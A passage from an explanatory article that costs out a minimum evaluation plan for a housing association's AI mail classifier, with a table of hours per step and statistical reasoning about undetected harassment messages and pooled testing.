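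This is a good objection to the full evaluation, but some of the work has to be done anyway. Cumberland Council, an English local authority that uses AI to sort a shared mailbox, found that most of the effort goes into having the service define what "good" looks like. Ranking messages by severity is part of that work.

A minimum version for the housing association might look like this. The hours are rough estimates:

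| Step | Minimum version | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rank messages and set a cost | Six people, including two tenants, meet for three hours | 18 |
| Follow messages | Log each message that one team forwards to another, with both dates | 5 |
| Read unflagged messages | Read 20 random ones a week, at a minute each | 17 |
| Check the categories | Name the category in the automatic reply and invite corrections | 2 |
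| Repeat | Rerun 100 old messages after each change and read those whose label changed | 4 |

The total is 46 hours. In Beskorovainyi's study, the classifier saved at least seven and a half minutes per appeal. At that rate, the association would recover the 46 hours after about 370 messages.

The weekly reading can reveal a serious failure, but it can't show that the classifier is safe. If staff read 1,040 unflagged messages in a year and found no harassment, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged messages could still be about harassment. That would be almost 60 out of 20,000 unflagged messages a year. Any spare hours would be better spent looking up the first messages of tenants who later opened a harassment case.

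Small agencies can also pool their test messages. Ten housing associations that each receive five harassment messages a year would together have 50. If the classifier misses none, 29 are enough to show that its miss rate is below 10%. The associations would have to agree on what counts as harassment and protect the tenants' identities, and a good pooled result could still hide a failure at one of them.

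An association that can't spare even 46 hours could still use software to suggest which team should get a message, but shouldn't use it to decide which messages staff read last.
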